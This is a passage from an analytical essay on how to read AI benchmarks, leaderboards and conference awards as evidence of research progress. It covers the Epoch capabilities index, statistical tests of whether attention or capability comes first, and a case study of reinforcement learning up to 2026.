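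A flat curve can mean that systems have reached the ceiling, that the methods have stopped improving, or that researchers have lost interest and few are trying to beat the record. Because of the last possibility, a leaderboard partly measures research attention. The 241 late jumps are also a reason not to treat a stalled benchmark as the end of a method's progress.

The data came from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to their benchmark scores. It was the most direct way to get from a method's publications to its results, but it was incomplete. Ott and colleagues compared it with a sample of 365 papers that cited 20 benchmark datasets, and estimated that it held about a third of the record results. Only 14 of the sampled papers reported a record, so the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Meta, which owned the site, shut it down in 2025. Analysts can still use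 archived copies, such as the July 2022 export behind this study, but have to collect newer results separately.

ARC-AGI-3 is a recent example of saturation. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra's six scores lie between 96.7% and 99.9%, leaving almost no room to detect a better system. In the Standard harness they lie between 17.5% and 62.7%, so the same games can still distinguish between systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also claims that the model reached the measurable limit of two other tests, with 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on the security test ExploitBench.

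### The choice of tests and the winning method

Which method ranks first can also depend on which tests the organisers include. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed more than 55 of the models from Narang and colleagues' comparison of Transformer modifications, ranking them on every possible set of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a language benchmark. The 70 sets produced six different winners, and the order of the top three was even less stable.

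Narang and colleagues had found that most of these modifications made no meaningful difference, so some of the changes in rank probably involved models that were almost equal. But the problem also appeared on other benchmarks. On a vision benchmark with 19 tasks, the rankings of 32 models on single tasks had an average rank correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, meaning that on average they ordered about 80% of pairs the same way. On a benchmark for long texts and other long sequences, the model with the best overall score came first on none of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list. Averaging favors models that do fairly well across tasks, so the top model overall may not be the best choice for one particular task.

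The choice of tasks in a benchmark can favour a whole family of methods. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, require a system to relate two or more pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this suits Transformers, whose attention mechanism can compare the pieces directly, and that an equally reasonable set of tasks might have encouraged other designs.

They also argue that fashion affects scores. Once a family of methods becomes popular, more researchers adapt it, tune it and find better configurations, so its results improve. They accept this as a legitimate way to make progress, but ask how much another family would have gained from the same time, talent and computing power. The paper does not test the argument directly, but the fair re-tests of metric learning and optimisers found the same effect on a small scale, with old methods doing much better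 once tuned. If the argument is right, a rising score is partly a result of research attention, so it isn't fully independent evidence that a popular method deserved the attention.

Researchers also build on one another's published test results, copying settings and starting from successful models. In principle, this can tailor a whole field's methods to one set of test questions. But Dehghani and colleagues cite studies that built new test sets, or examined machine learning competitions, and found less of this overfitting than theory would allow.

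### Combining many benchmarks

An index over many benchmarks reduces the problems of saturation and of choosing the tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the statistical model that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* introduced:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. With α = 1, the expected score rises to 73% for a system one unit more capable and 88% for a system two units more capable. Under this formula, going from 73% to 88% therefore represents the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 73%, which corrects for the flattening of scores as a benchmark saturates.

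A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs. Systems tested on several benchmarks connect the results of the others, so the index can compare a 2023 model with a 2025 model even if they share no benchmark.

The index also agrees fairly well with a separate measure, the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues, who designed the index, fitted the relationship on about 60% of the systems with known time horizons and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

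Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering scores, so it also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards. It warns that developers can optimise for benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models may do so more aggressively. Another problem is that many of the outside scores come from different evaluation harnesses.

Flawed questions can also distort the index, because the basic formula assumes that a perfect system would score 100%. With that assumption and α set to 1, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified is a gain of 0.35 units. If the real ceiling was 84%, the same rise is a gain of about 1.15 units. Leaked answers distort the index in the opposite direction, by making systems look more capable than they are.

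A single number also hides differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A method that improves only one skill may barely move the index. Epoch also publishes indices for single domains such as mathematics and software engineering, which would show such an improvement more clearly.

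The units of Epoch's index also need careful interpretation. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that no measure of AI capability guarantees that each extra unit means the same improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie the index to a quantity people can interpret, but this makes the result harder to understand. Estimates for the newest benchmarks are even less reliable, since few systems do well on them yet and the formula probably overestimates their difficulty. Past values can change when Epoch adds data, so an analyst should save a dated copy.

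### Leaderboards and highlights side by side

| | Leaderboards | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| What they measure | Performance on a particular test | Judges' opinion of a paper |
| What they credit | A whole system, including its harness | The contribution of one paper, often a method |
| Noise | Moderate: identical models differed by 17 points in Chatbot Arena | High: two NeurIPS committees chose 29 and 25 highlights and agreed on 3 |
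| Delay | Often none for a major release | Months after submission |
| Ways to game them | Publishing the best of many versions, training on the answers, choosing a favourable harness | Citing likely referees, presenting the work for a broad audience |
| Unpublished work | Includes closed models but not their methods | Missing |
| Negative results | Rarely visible | Visible when a paper about a failure wins a place |

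Leaderboards provide timely evidence only if an analyst reads them directly rather than through papers. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the median paper tested models that scored 10.45 points below the best available model on the Epoch index, and that this gap was growing by about 4 points a year. These figures rely on estimated test dates for many papers. Among the 746 papers that stated their test date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Only 18.4% of full-text papers gave the date, so it is often impossible to tell which generation of models a published score describes.

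Leaderboard results and highlights are not independent. Dehghani and colleagues describe how referees criticise papers that omit a popular benchmark or fall short of its best score. A strong result can therefore help a paper win acceptance, and perhaps a highlight, so doing well on both measures doesn't count as two separate confirmations of a method.

Leaderboards are better evidence than highlights of whether systems are improving at a task, as long as the evaluation harness stays the same, the questions have held up in an audit and the top scores are well below the maximum. Over several years, an index of multiple benchmarks is better, because few single benchmarks last that long. Highlights cannot show whether systems are improving, since committees also reward papers about failures.

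Fair re-tests are needed to tell whether a particular method caused the improvement. The closest comparison on a leaderboard is between entries that differ in one setting, such as Astra's levels of reasoning effort, and even then the results differed between harnesses. A method's use in the top ten systems is weak evidence that it helps if the bottom ten use it too.

Highlights are better than leaderboards for finding new ideas that nobody has yet built into a leading system. An oral can draw attention to a method that has been tested only on small models and so would not appear near the top of a leaderboard. Noise in the selection matters less for this purpose, because the reader is looking for papers to examine and can judge each one's evidence directly.

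Leaderboards and highlights can also give different impressions of a method. If a method collects highlights but no leading system seems to use it, it may work only in small models, developers of leading systems may be using it without disclosing it, or it may be too new. Testing it in models of several sizes would help distinguish the first explanation from the others. If leading systems use a method that no longer earns highlights, it has probably become standard.

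## Testing whether attention comes before or after capability

Leaderboard results and paper counts are both dated, so an analyst can compare a method's scores with its share of papers over time and see which changed first. The share should rise first if attention produces progress, and the scores should rise first if good results attract researchers. Statisticians say that the series that changes earlier leads and the other lags.

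### Comparing changes instead of levels

Any two series that rise steadily will correlate, so a correlation between attention and capability is a poor test of which comes first. The table gives an invented example over nine years, the length of the period Khanbayov and Kurban studied.

| Year | Topic's papers per 1,000 | Change | Test score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | 40 | |
| 2 | 11 | +1 | 41 | +1 |
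| 3 | 14 | +3 | 42 | +1 |
| 4 | 15 | +1 | 45 | +3 |
| 5 | 18 | +3 | 48 | +3 |
| 6 | 19 | +1 | 49 | +1 |
| 7 | 22 | +3 | 50 | +1 |
| 8 | 23 | +1 | 53 | +3 |
| 9 | 26 | +3 | 56 | +3 |

The topic's papers per thousand and the score have a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, but their yearly changes have a correlation of exactly zero. In the four years when the topic gained 3 papers per thousand, the score rose by 3 points twice and by 1 point twice, and it did the same in the four years when the topic gained 1.

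Real publication data show a similar pattern. In *What's next?*, Ofer and Linial (2023) forecast the popularity of 125 topics five years ahead, using PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical papers. They defined popularity as a topic's share of papers indexed that year. A simple model using only the topic's popularity five years earlier explained 97.3% of the variation in popularity, mostly because big topics stay big. When the target was the percentage change in popularity, the equivalent model explained 0.4% of the variation.

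Their best model also used patents, the ratio of review articles to original research, and a numerical representation of each topic's name, and it explained 44.7% of the variation in the change. Ofer and Linial acknowledge that some of this may be hindsight, because the language model that produced the representations was trained on text up to about 2018 and could have picked up which topics later became popular. They also found that topics with many reviews relative to original research tended to lose popularity later. An analyst could look for the same sign in machine learning, but arXiv's rule against unrefereed computer science reviews would distort the ratio in recent years.

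Shifting one series in time does not remove the problem with levels. For the gene-editing technique CRISPR, Ofer and Linial found that the number of papers correlated at 0.93 with patents filed in the same year, 0.98 with patents from a year earlier and 0.88 with patents from a year later. They read this as a sign that patents lead papers, which is plausible because inventors have a reason to file before they publish. But both series rose steeply, and when two curves both accelerate, shifting one in time can improve the fit just because of their shapes. Repeating the comparison with yearly changes would be a much harder test.

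A change in a topic's share is usually best measured as the change in its logarithm, so that going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 5% to 10%. Test scores near a ceiling also need converting, which the S-shaped formula behind Epoch's index does.

### How little nine years can show

Nine yearly counts give eight yearly changes. To test whether attention leads capability by one year, the analyst pairs each change in share with the next year's change in score, which leaves seven pairs. Testing a two-year lead leaves six.

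To pass the usual 5% test, a correlation has to exceed 0.71 with eight pairs, 0.75 with seven, and 0.81 with six. If the true correlation between the changes were 0.5, which would be a substantial link, a test on eight pairs would detect it less than one time in four. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 29 yearly changes, and most of today's methods are much younger than 29 years.

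Analysts make this worse by trying several time shifts and reporting the best one. Testing all five yearly shifts from two years early to two years late, each at the 5% significance level, gives about a 23% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent, so it is better to choose a single shift beforehand.

Monthly arXiv counts would supply over a hundred points for the same nine years, but they would help less than that many independent points, because neighbouring months resemble each other and most methods have taken off only once in that time. Capability data are also too uneven for monthly analysis, since important models appear at irregular intervals.

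Pooling many methods is more promising. The analyst collects the yearly changes for, say, forty methods and subtracts each year's average across the methods. This removes anything that affected all of them alike, such as a year in which conferences expanded or everyone bought more compute. The remaining question is whether the methods that gained more attention than the others in one year also gained more capability in the next. A regression can put a number on it:

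capability change in year t = a + b × (capability change in year t − 1) + c × (attention change in year t − 1).

The term with b accounts for the possibility that a method that improved last year will keep improving. The coefficient c then measures whether last year's attention helps predict this year's gain. Economists call this a Granger test, after Clive Granger, and swapping the two series tests the opposite order. With a single method, all three coefficients would have to be estimated from seven pairs. Forty methods would give 280 pairs, though related methods would not be independent.

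Even a clear result would show only that attention predicts gains. Researchers often hear that a method works months before anyone publishes the evidence, and they may start writing about it right away. Attention would then rise before the published scores did, even though the capability came first.

Dating errors bias the test the other way, making capability seem to come first, because conference papers appear months after the work they report. If a result from June inspires a paper that reaches the proceedings the following year, the result will seem to lead by a full year in yearly data. Dating each paper by its first public version, usually a preprint, removes much of this delay.

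### Dating language models and diffusion models

Language models and diffusion models rose most sharply in Khanbayov and Kurban's data. Each took off only once, which is too little to correlate yearly changes, but an analyst can still compare the dates when attention and capability rose.

For language models, the lag between capability and attention depends on which milestone is used to date the capability. If it is GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, attention lagged by about three years. At the five conferences, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" in their keywords through 2022. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. As a share of papers, that was a rise from under 3.9% in 2022 to 7.8% in 2023 and 18.8% in 2025.

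An analyst who instead measured from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would find a lag of a year or less. GPT-3's release is the better date for what the method could do, and ChatGPT's for when the public could see it. The long delay after GPT-3 may mean that most researchers respond to a capability once they can use it cheaply themselves, rather than when a company first demonstrates it.

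The delay may also be shorter than it looks. "Fewer than 340" is an upper limit covering several years, so it could hide fast early growth. If there were 100 such papers in 2019 and 330 in 2022 (invented numbers), the count would have more than tripled while the conferences grew 1.6-fold. On a linear chart, that growth would still look flat beside 3,720. Plotting the share from Khanbayov and Kurban's public data on a logarithmic scale would show when the rise began.

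Diffusion models had almost no papers before 2021, although the paper that made them practical dates from 2020.

| Year | Diffusion papers | Share of all papers | Share compared with previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 128 | 1.5% | |
| 2023 | 757 | 6.2% | 4.3 times |
| 2024 | 1,696 | 11.8% | 1.9 times |
| 2025 | 2,101 | 10.6% | 0.9 times |

Diffusion models also produced strong results before they attracted wide attention. Imagen, a diffusion model, won a NeurIPS award in 2022, when the five conferences together had 128 papers on the topic. The topic's share of papers quadrupled the following year.

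Some attention always comes before capability, because a few researchers must work on a method before it can succeed. The evidence from these two cases concerns the thousands of papers that came after the breakthroughs and so cannot have caused them. Those papers may well have helped language models and image generators keep improving after 2022, but the money and compute that arrived at the same time also helped.

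### Popular methods outside the frontier models

Both cases are famous because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often methods attract attention without leading to progress. An analyst also needs to examine methods that drew many papers but have had less influence on the strongest systems.

Federated learning trains one model across many phones or hospitals without gathering their data in one place. Graph neural networks work on data made of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule. In Khanbayov and Kurban's ranking, each averaged about as many papers a year as interpretability and about a sixth as many as reinforcement learning. Graph neural networks joined ICLR's twenty most common keywords in 2020 and federated learning in 2022, and both were still there in 2025.

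Neither topic plays an obvious part in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, the two models Barnett examined. Both models are Transformers, and their developers trained them in data centres on text they had already collected. If progress is measured by use in leading language models, both topics received attention without progress.

Chatbot performance would be an unfair measure of progress in federated learning or graph neural networks, because neither method was meant to build a better chatbot. Google has used federated learning to improve word suggestions on its phone keyboard, and Google DeepMind built its weather-forecasting model GraphCast around a graph neural network. A proper test of federated learning would measure how close it comes to the accuracy of a model trained on pooled data. A test of graph neural networks could measure their error in predicting the properties of molecules.

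The Transformer is the opposite case. Papers with that label grew only modestly, yet nearly every leading language model uses the method. So a fair test has to start from a list of methods chosen without regard to how many papers they attracted or how well they succeeded, then sort them by whether attention rose and whether capability rose. Khanbayov and Kurban built a table of this kind, although the outcome they measured was a further rise in attention rather than capability.

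### An early-warning test

Khanbayov and Kurban asked whether the publication record shows signs that a topic is about to surge. They began with five topics that had already surged: Transformers, diffusion models, large language models, and two techniques for building 3D scenes from images, neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting. Each topic surged across conferences one to three years after papers on it first appeared in appreciable numbers. From these cases they derived four criteria, all of which a topic must meet to be flagged.

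1. The keyword first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
2. Its papers multiplied by at least 2.5 in one of the two latest yearly intervals.
3. It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
4. It had between 5 and 300 papers in the current year.

They applied these to the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022, then tracked the topics' paper counts from 2023 to 2025. They said a topic had "exploded" if its count in any of those years was at least three times its 2022 count.

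| Flag in 2022 | Exploded | Did not explode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Of the 71 flagged topics, 19 exploded, a precision of 27%. Of the 30 topics that exploded, 19 had been flagged, a recall of 63%. The base rate was 13.5% (30 of all 223 topics exploded), so flagged topics exploded at about twice the base rate.

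The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of the signal without depending on the base rate. It divides the flag's frequency among topics that exploded by its frequency among those that did not:

likelihood ratio = (19/30) / (52/193) = 0.633 / 0.269 ≈ 2.35.

An analyst applies the ratio by multiplying it by the odds of an explosion before seeing a flag. Those odds were 30 to 193, or 0.155. After a flag they become 0.155 × 2.35 ≈ 0.365, which is a probability of 27%. A topic without a flag had a 7% chance. Unlike the 27%, the ratio can apply to another period with a different base rate, though it may change if the conferences do.

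The test gave the right answer for 160 of 223 topics, or 72%, while a rule that never predicted an explosion would have been right for 86.5%. Accuracy is the wrong standard for rare events, since the never-predict rule would miss every explosion. But the test's lower score does reflect a weakness, because about three out of four of its flags were false alarms.

The sample is also small. If the topics were independent, the 95% ranges would be about 18% to 38% for the precision and 1.6 to 3.4 for the likelihood ratio. But related labels tend to surge together, so the true ranges are wider.

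The test is only partly out-of-sample. Khanbayov and Kurban fixed the thresholds on data from 2017 to 2021, but they concede that they tuned the criteria on five topics that surged later, including Gaussian splatting, which emerged only in 2024. The effect on the results may be small. If three of the five topics are among the 19 hits, removing them lowers the precision to 24% and the ratio to 2.2. It is harder to say how many other sets of criteria would have looked reasonable to someone who did not know which topics had surged.

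### What an explosion amounts to

A threefold rise in a topic's paper count partly reflects the growth of the conferences. The five together went from 8,733 papers in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025, a factor of 2.27, so a topic that tripled by 2025 increased its share by about a third (3 / 2.27 ≈ 1.32). Tripling earlier meant a larger gain in share, because the conferences had grown less by then. A topic that tripled by 2024 increased its share by 82%, and one that tripled by 2023 more than doubled it.

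Because the bar is so low, small differences decide which topics pass. Federated learning and causal inference, which studies cause and effect in data, were both flagged in 2022 and peaked at 2.5 times their 2022 counts. Both count as false alarms, but if they peaked in 2025, they grew slightly faster than the field, raising their shares by about 10%. Offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from recorded data, peaked at only 1.6 times its 2022 count and clearly fell back.

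The misses came largely from the first criterion, novelty. Interpretability grew 4.4-fold and "generative models" 4.8-fold, but both terms were in use before 2020. An analyst who relies on the flags will miss old subjects that revive. A future test would do better to measure growth in a topic's share of papers, with the threshold set in advance. This would also allow for conferences ceasing to grow, which would make a threefold rise in papers much harder to reach.

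The larger limitation is that the outcome is measured in papers. Conclusions about capability require knowing how often topics that explode also bring large gains in performance, and nobody counted that here. Invented numbers show how much the signal weakens between papers and capability. Suppose that 30% of exploding topics brought a large gain, that 10% of the others did, and that a flag helps predict gains only by helping predict explosions.

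- For a flagged topic, the chance of a large gain is 0.27 × 30% + 0.73 × 10% ≈ 15%.
- For any topic at all, it is 0.135 × 30% + 0.865 × 10% ≈ 13%.

A signal that doubles the chance of more papers would move the chance of a large gain by less than three percentage points.

The signal would also come late. Diffusion models seem to meet the criteria in 2022, with 128 papers after almost none before 2021, but the paper that made them practical was already two years old. The test gives early warning that many researchers will work on a method, but not of the advance that makes the method practical.

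Khanbayov and Kurban also applied the criteria to 2025 and found 126 candidates, about 34 of which would explode if the old precision held. "Reasoning" went from 47 papers in 2024 to 216 in 2025, and they project 500 or more a year by 2026–2027. For mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a network, they expect 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, up from 100 in 2025. Forecasters can turn these projections into questions with clear answers. They would need a separate question about test scores to forecast whether systems will reason better, because paper counts only measure what researchers write about.

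### Whether work on a benchmark raises its scores

Benchmarks show the link between effort and results more closely, because each leaderboard entry records both an attempt and its score. In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) studied about 2,000 entries on 25 popular benchmarks from Papers With Code. They grouped researchers and institutions into communities that went beyond co-authorship. Communities were more likely to set new records if they combined several institutions, included both universities and companies, and kept working on a benchmark over time.

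Groups that succeed have more reason to continue, so persistence may be a result of success rather than evidence that sustained attention improves results. The European Commission's *AI research* (2021), a summary of the study, notes that a community was more likely to beat a benchmark if it included a firm such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook. These firms could afford larger training runs, which would raise scores even if the number of people stayed the same. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn against extending the results beyond the benchmarks they chose, and attention and gains are most likely to coincide on popular benchmarks.

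There is a mechanical link as well. Suppose that every entry on a leaderboard is an independent draw from the same range of scores, so that nobody is learning anything. The first entry is a record by definition, the second has a 1 in 2 chance of beating it, and the nth has a 1 in n chance of being the best so far. The expected number of records is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which is about 2.9 after 10 entries and 5.2 after 100. The 25 benchmarks averaged about 80 entries each, which would give five records apiece by luck alone. More attempts always raise the best score, so an analyst who wants to know whether a field is learning should follow the typical entry as well as the record. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that the entries below the record hold a useful part of the activity.

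Ott and colleagues give the timing for a much larger set of benchmarks. In language processing, researchers created new benchmarks fastest between 2015 and 2018, and the largest relative gains clustered around 2018 and 2019, so activity seems to come a year or two before results.

However, their way of measuring gains could produce that pattern by itself. They express each new record as a fraction of the total improvement from a benchmark's first result to its best one. Those fractions add up to 1, so the average gain is 50% for a benchmark with two records after its first result and 10% for one with ten. A wave of young benchmarks with few records each would soon be followed by a wave of large relative gains. In computer vision, Ott and colleagues found such varied patterns that they warn against simple stories about benchmark activity and progress. Only about half of the 3,765 benchmarks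 had results from three or more dates, so the other half cannot show a trend.

Research on language inference suggests how attention could improve capability. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019) surveys benchmarks for inference tasks, which require a program to draw conclusions that a text does not state. A series of challenges that began in 2005 tested whether programs could tell if one sentence follows from another. Some systems that compared words did little better than guessing in the first two rounds. These challenges dominated the subject for years, and their datasets stayed small. Most benchmarks after 2015 were much larger, a few with more than 100,000 examples, which made it possible to train neural networks on them. By 2019 neural networks led nearly all the leaderboards.

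The new methods needed the datasets that people had built, so part of the gain probably did come from attention. In the decade before, attention without enough data had led to little progress. The improvement may be smaller than the scores suggest, since Storks and colleagues report that researchers had found statistical quirks in several datasets that let a system guess the answer without understanding the text.

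One way to test the link more directly is to compare, for each benchmark, the number of submissions in one year with the share of the remaining gap between the best system and human performance that closes in the next. This avoids most of the problems with comparing totals, which would mislead because easy benchmarks close the gap quickly, old ones have had more time to collect entries, and solved ones stop attracting them. For example, a benchmark with 20 submissions and no gap left may have been easier than one with 200 submissions and half of its gap remaining.

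### Weighing the opposite order

Gains on a benchmark can also attract more work to it. Storks and colleagues describe how benchmarks draw in researchers, and the European Commission's summary adds that careers and funding depend on scores once a benchmark becomes influential. It warns that very quick progress may mean researchers have fitted their methods to the test.

Companies strengthen the effect by choosing what to show. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks developers highlight serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation. If a developer highlights a test because its new model does well on it, and other researchers then start working on that test, a capability gain has caused the attention.

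Sudden gains on a quiet benchmark are evidence for the same view. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), which studies AI evaluation, distinguishes saturation from stagnation, where the top scores have stalled below the ceiling. Stagnation can end when a new kind of system arrives, as the coalition says happened with the first version of ARC-AGI. Because the jump then comes from work done elsewhere, counting papers about the benchmark would not have predicted it.

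If gains in capability attract attention, an unusually large jump in scores should be followed by an unusually large rise in papers a year or two later, and a rise in papers that earlier results don't explain should have little effect on scores. If attention produces gains, those unexplained rises should be followed by higher scores. An analyst can test this by finding cases in which attention to a method rose for reasons other than its results, such as a funder's call for proposals or a competition with a fixed deadline, and comparing the method's later scores with those of similar methods that had no such push.

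The evidence here suggests that the large surges in attention followed capability, by up to three years in language models and about two in diffusion models. Steady gains on an existing benchmark are more likely to result partly from the number of people working on it, though compute and luck also explain an unknown share.

Declining methods could be a better test than rising ones. Diffusion models' share fell in 2025, but their paper count was still growing, so total effort had not yet shrunk. Generative adversarial networks, which diffusion models displaced, are a better candidate. If their image scores stalled before researchers began to leave, the loss of attention was a response to the stall. If the scores stalled only afterwards, attention may have been driving them, but the analyst would also have to check that somebody was still training these networks at full size, because a method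 cannot set new records if nobody runs it with modern compute.

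## A full assessment of one method: reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2026

Researchers first used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, mainly for games and robots. Developers now also use it to teach language models to work through hard problems.

*The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, December 2025) analysed all the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2024 and 2025 and called reinforcement learning and robotics "the dominant and fastest-growing field" at the conference. It linked the result to a renewed push towards robots and agents that learn by interacting with the world. A reader could easily conclude that reinforcement learning works better than it used to and will keep improving.

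### Choosing the outcome

Nobody in 2026 can choose an outcome to measure without already knowing that reasoning models did well, but it still helps to write the claims down before looking at the papers. The strongest documented systems are language models, so this assessment uses solving mathematics problems as the task and the same language model without reinforcement learning as the older alternative.

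- The method is *improving* if it raises a leading model's score when both versions use the same amount of inference, which is the compute a model spends on answering.
- The method is *scaling* if another tenfold increase in its training compute would still add at least 10 percentage points on a test that has room for higher scores.

Suppose a reader starts at even odds on both claims and multiplies the odds by each signal's likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The ratios below are rough judgements, and another careful reader might halve or double any of them.

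### Dominant and fastest-growing

Praas and colleagues give no counts, shares or category definitions, so others have to test their claim with different data. Whether reinforcement learning was dominant depends on how broadly each topic is defined. Authors at NeurIPS 2025 used language-model keywords about twice as often as reinforcement learning ones. Khanbayov and Kurban's main text puts reinforcement learning well ahead of large language models at NeurIPS and ICLR, but their appendix shows language models overtaking it at both by 2025. The main text seems to use totals since 2017 and counts that include sub-topics, while the appendix tracks single labels year by year.

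The claim about growth is also unclear. NeurIPS grew by 31% between 2024 and 2025, so a topic with a constant share of papers would have grown by 31% too. Across the five conferences, papers labelled "reasoning" rose 4.6-fold that year and papers on video generation 4.2-fold. NeurIPS had 505 reinforcement learning papers, so if the topic had grown there as fast as "reasoning", it would have had only about 110 the year before. A jump that large is hard to reconcile with the steady yearly increases that Khanbayov and Kurban describe. Praas and colleagues probably meant that reinforcement learning added the most papers, or grew fastest among a few broad fields.

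A large field that includes robotics could top such a list whether or not its methods were getting better, so the claim's likelihood ratio should be about 1.1 for improving and 1 for scaling.

### A flat share and a changed subject

Reinforcement learning's share of papers at the five conferences rose from 5.6% in 2017 to 6.1% in 2025, but the change in the mix of conferences could explain the whole rise. A flat share is equally likely whether or not the method is improving, so its likelihood ratio is 1 for both claims.

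But the papers behind the share changed a great deal. In the *'RL scaling' directory*, a reading list by the writer Gwern, the 2019 entries include a program that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II, a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube, and simulated agents that learned to use tools. Only a few concern language. The 2025 entries include competitive programming with reasoning models, OpenAI's GPT-5, and reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning, along with work on games and robots. One person chose the entries, so the list can illustrate the shift but not measure it.

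*ACL vs EMNLP*, an analysis on a personal website, covers samples of about 150 papers each from ACL and its sister conference, Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). Reinforcement learning appeared in 5 of the sampled ACL papers from 2025 and 14 from 2026. At EMNLP, it appeared in none of the sampled papers from 2024 and 4 from 2025. The rise at ACL is only just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but the rise at EMNLP makes the shift more believable.

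Khanbayov and Kurban noticed that reinforcement learning's growth accelerated in 2024 and 2025. They suggest that research on making language models reason and follow human preferences set off a second wave of papers. Praas and colleagues gave a different explanation, a push towards robots and physical systems. Neither team tested its explanation. Khanbayov and Kurban's public labels could be used for a direct check, by counting how many reinforcement learning papers each year also carry a language-model label.

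If half of the 1,202 papers from 2025 concerned language models (an invented proportion), the other half would make up 3.0% of all papers. Reinforcement learning outside language models would then have lost almost half its share since 2017, while work on language models grew from nearly nothing to make up the loss.

Researchers who moved the method into language models presumably saw results there, but they may also have been following fashion. A fair likelihood ratio for this move is 1.5 for the claim that the method is improving and 1 for the claim that it is scaling. All the evidence from paper counts would therefore move a reader from 50% to about 62% on the first claim and leave the second at 50%.

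### Two awards that point in opposite directions

NeurIPS (2025) announced seven award papers, four winners and three runners-up. Two are specifically about reinforcement learning. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* was a winner, and *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* was a runner-up. The conference's awards page lists the same results and shows that both papers were also orals.

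In the winning paper, Wang, Javali and colleagues tried networks of up to 1,024 layers, while most recent work on reinforcement learning had used about 2 to 5. Their simulated agents had to move around or handle objects to reach a commanded goal. Without demonstrations or rewards, the agents had to explore on their own and learn which actions made reaching a goal more likely. Deeper networks improved an existing algorithm's performance by 2 to 50 times, depending on the task, and the agents also learned new kinds of behaviour.

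This is evidence about scaling, since the researchers ran the same method at several sizes. But they tested only one algorithm, in simulation, and the agents learned from their own experience without outside rewards, so the result may not apply to language models that learn from a reward for each correct answer.

In the other paper, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared language models before and after training on problems whose answers a program can check. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better than the originals when k was small but worse when k was large.

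This can happen, for example, on a hypothetical test with two problems. The original model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. The trained model has a 90% chance on the first problem and no chance on the second.

| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

Training made this model far more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Yue and colleagues found such narrowing in many cases as training went on. They concluded that the original models could already produce the reasoning the trained models used. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results, and none came close to what the original models could achieve with many attempts. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, did add new ways of reasoning.

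Their finding limits the claims researchers can make for reinforcement learning, but it is also evidence that the method is improving in the sense defined above. Most users want a correct answer on the first attempt, and the trained models gave one more often. Yue and colleagues confined their conclusion to the training methods of the time and suggested that larger scale might change it.

The number of awards gets a likelihood ratio of 1, because committees choose noisily and honoured one paper on each side. The papers' contents are more useful. The runner-up gets a ratio of about 2 for the claim that reinforcement learning is improving. For the claim that it scales, the winner gets perhaps 1.3 and the runner-up 0.8, which nearly cancel out.

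### Reasoning models from o1 onward

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in late 2024. The company trained it with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Developers have published little about how much compute this training stage takes.

| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Roughly 1% of pretraining compute | Outside estimate |
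| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% of pretraining compute | DeepSeek's published figures |
| o3 | About 10 times o1's | OpenAI's launch chart |
| GPT-5 | About 10 times o3's | Inferred from test scores |
| Grok 4 | About equal to pretraining compute | A chart from xAI, its developer, without numbers |

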